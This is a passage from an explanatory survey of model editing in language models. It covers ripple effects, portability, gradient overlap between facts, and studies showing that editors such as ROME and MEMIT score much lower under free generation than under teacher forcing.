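| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Yes |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | No |
| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | No |
| Preservation | Is Tyka Nelson still Prince's sibling? | Yes |
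| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | Yes |

If the answer is "no", the edit may never take effect. For example, the model may work out that the founder of Paisley Park Records is Prince only after the edited layer has run, which is too late for the new value to be used. If the answer is "yes", the edit adds nearly the whole residual, even when the question is about Prince's mother and the edit should have no influence.

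Cohen and colleagues tested three editors on five language models. The editors changed the intended fact but did poorly on most of the six criteria. Larger models handled the consequences better, and edits to frequently mentioned entities caused more logical errors. Putting the new fact in the prompt gave the best results, so the models can draw many of these inferences when they read the fact. Much of the failure must therefore come from how the edit stores it.

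Later results also show that models often fail questions that depend on an edited fact, even when the edit itself succeeds. Datta and colleagues report portability, which scores questions that require reasoning with the edited fact. With a corrected version of ROME and a well-chosen layer, success on the edited zsRE prompts was 95% to 99% in three models, but portability was only 48% to 60%. On WikiCounterFact, portability in GPT-2 XL was 27%. In the FisherEdit experiments, Yang and colleagues edited Olmo-3-7B successively, and MEMIT's efficacy was 71.4% on CounterFact but 48.4% on a ripple-effects dataset, so even the edited facts were harder to write there. Another benchmark from 2023, MQuAKE, tests questions that chain several facts together.

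A model can store a fact and its reverse together. Nishi and colleagues trained a transformer on data that left out direct statements of some of the clockwise or anticlockwise relations, and before any edit it still answered questions about them with 94% to 99% accuracy. After an edit, accuracy on these questions fell about as much as accuracy on direct recall did.

*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) tests whether the similarity between two facts' gradients predicts if an edit to one carries over to the other. With $g$ again the gradient with respect to the layer's output, the inner product of the weight gradients for facts $a$ and $b$, each at a single token, is

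$$(g_a^T g_b)(k_a^T k_b),$$

which is large only if the keys overlap and the gradients at the output agree. A reversed statement usually fails the condition on the keys.

One remedy is to also edit the facts that follow from an edit, which *ChainEdit* (2025) does using logical rules. In the least-squares problem, each consequence with a different subject adds a column to $K_E$ and a target value. The number of columns can grow quickly. Cohen and colleagues point out, for example, that moving Rome from Italy to France also changes the country of the Colosseum and the language spoken in the city.

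A general rule may not fit in one layer. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced rules in three forms: a formula, a description in words, and a particular instance. The formula and description had their strongest effects in earlier layers than the instance did. This makes it unlikely that a single key-value pair can describe a rule, but it does not prove that a rule needs several edits, because tracing is a poor guide to where edits work.

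### The usual tests measure success

Many later studies score an edit by teacher forcing, which means giving the model the correct answer one token at a time and checking whether it predicts each next token. But a user sees text that the model generates from its own previous tokens, including anything it adds after the answer.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, compared the two situations. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets, and used edits to correct answers that the models had got wrong. In their realistic test, the prompt includes instructions, the model writes freely until it stops, and another language model judges the answer. These are the percentages of successful single edits with a corrected version of ROME and with MEMIT:

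| Model and editor | CounterFact, standard | CounterFact, free | QAEdit, standard | QAEdit, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat, ROME | 99.6 | 83.6 | 95.5 | 58.5 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, MEMIT | 99.7 | 79.7 | 92.9 | 55.2 |
| Mistral-7B, ROME | 96.5 | 86.6 | 84.5 | 55.5 |
| Mistral-7B, MEMIT | 96.2 | 88.7 | 85.0 | 56.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, ROME | 99.9 | 87.7 | 98.7 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, MEMIT | 99.8 | 88.2 | 96.7 | 64.9 |

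The study's best-known comparison is a success rate of 38.5% against about 96% in earlier work. The 38.5% is an average over six editors on Llama-2, including two that add outside memory to the model and scored 1.2% and 21.6%. The two least-squares editors did better but still failed on 31% to 45% of the QAEdit questions. Fine-tuning, which looked clearly worse than ROME in the original tests, reached 61.1% on Llama-2 and 56.0% on Llama-3.

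To find the causes, Yang and colleagues changed one part of the test at a time on 3,000 QAEdit questions in Llama-3. ROME's success rate fell from 98.5% to 93.0% when they added instructions to the prompt, to 85.1% when the model had to continue from its own tokens, to 78.3% when a language model judged whether the answer was right, and to 55.6% when the model could write until it stopped.

The last step caused the largest loss. Some models kept repeating the answer, and others continued with irrelevant or false statements. One possible reason is that the search for a target value rewards the new object regardless of what comes after it. The residual also stays at the subject's token while the model writes, so it can keep pushing the model toward the same words. But part of the loss may come from the model or the judge, because a model without instruction tuning often runs on after a correct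 answer even without any edits.

The smaller loss on CounterFact may be partly due to its short answers. Park and Jo found that 98% of its new objects have only one token under Llama-3's tokenizer, compared with 16% in KAMEL, a dataset with longer answers. A one-token answer has no earlier answer tokens for teacher forcing to correct. When they scored their own edits from generated text, efficacy for batches of 500 CounterFact edits was 82% to 86% in one diffusion model and 93% to 95% in another, across generation settings.

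Successive edits look much worse under free generation. After 1,000 single edits on QAEdit, ROME and MEMIT each succeeded on at most 0.2% of the facts in all three models, while fine-tuning averaged 40.5%. The original ROME and MEMIT do not account for earlier edits, so these figures do not apply to newer editors that do. MEMIT's best result came from writing all 1,000 facts into Llama-3 in one batch, but it still succeeded on fewer than 30% of them. If Yang and colleagues kept the usual $\lambda$ of 15,000, that setting may explain part of the failure, since Yoon and colleagues got much better results with a larger value for batches of about this size in the same model.
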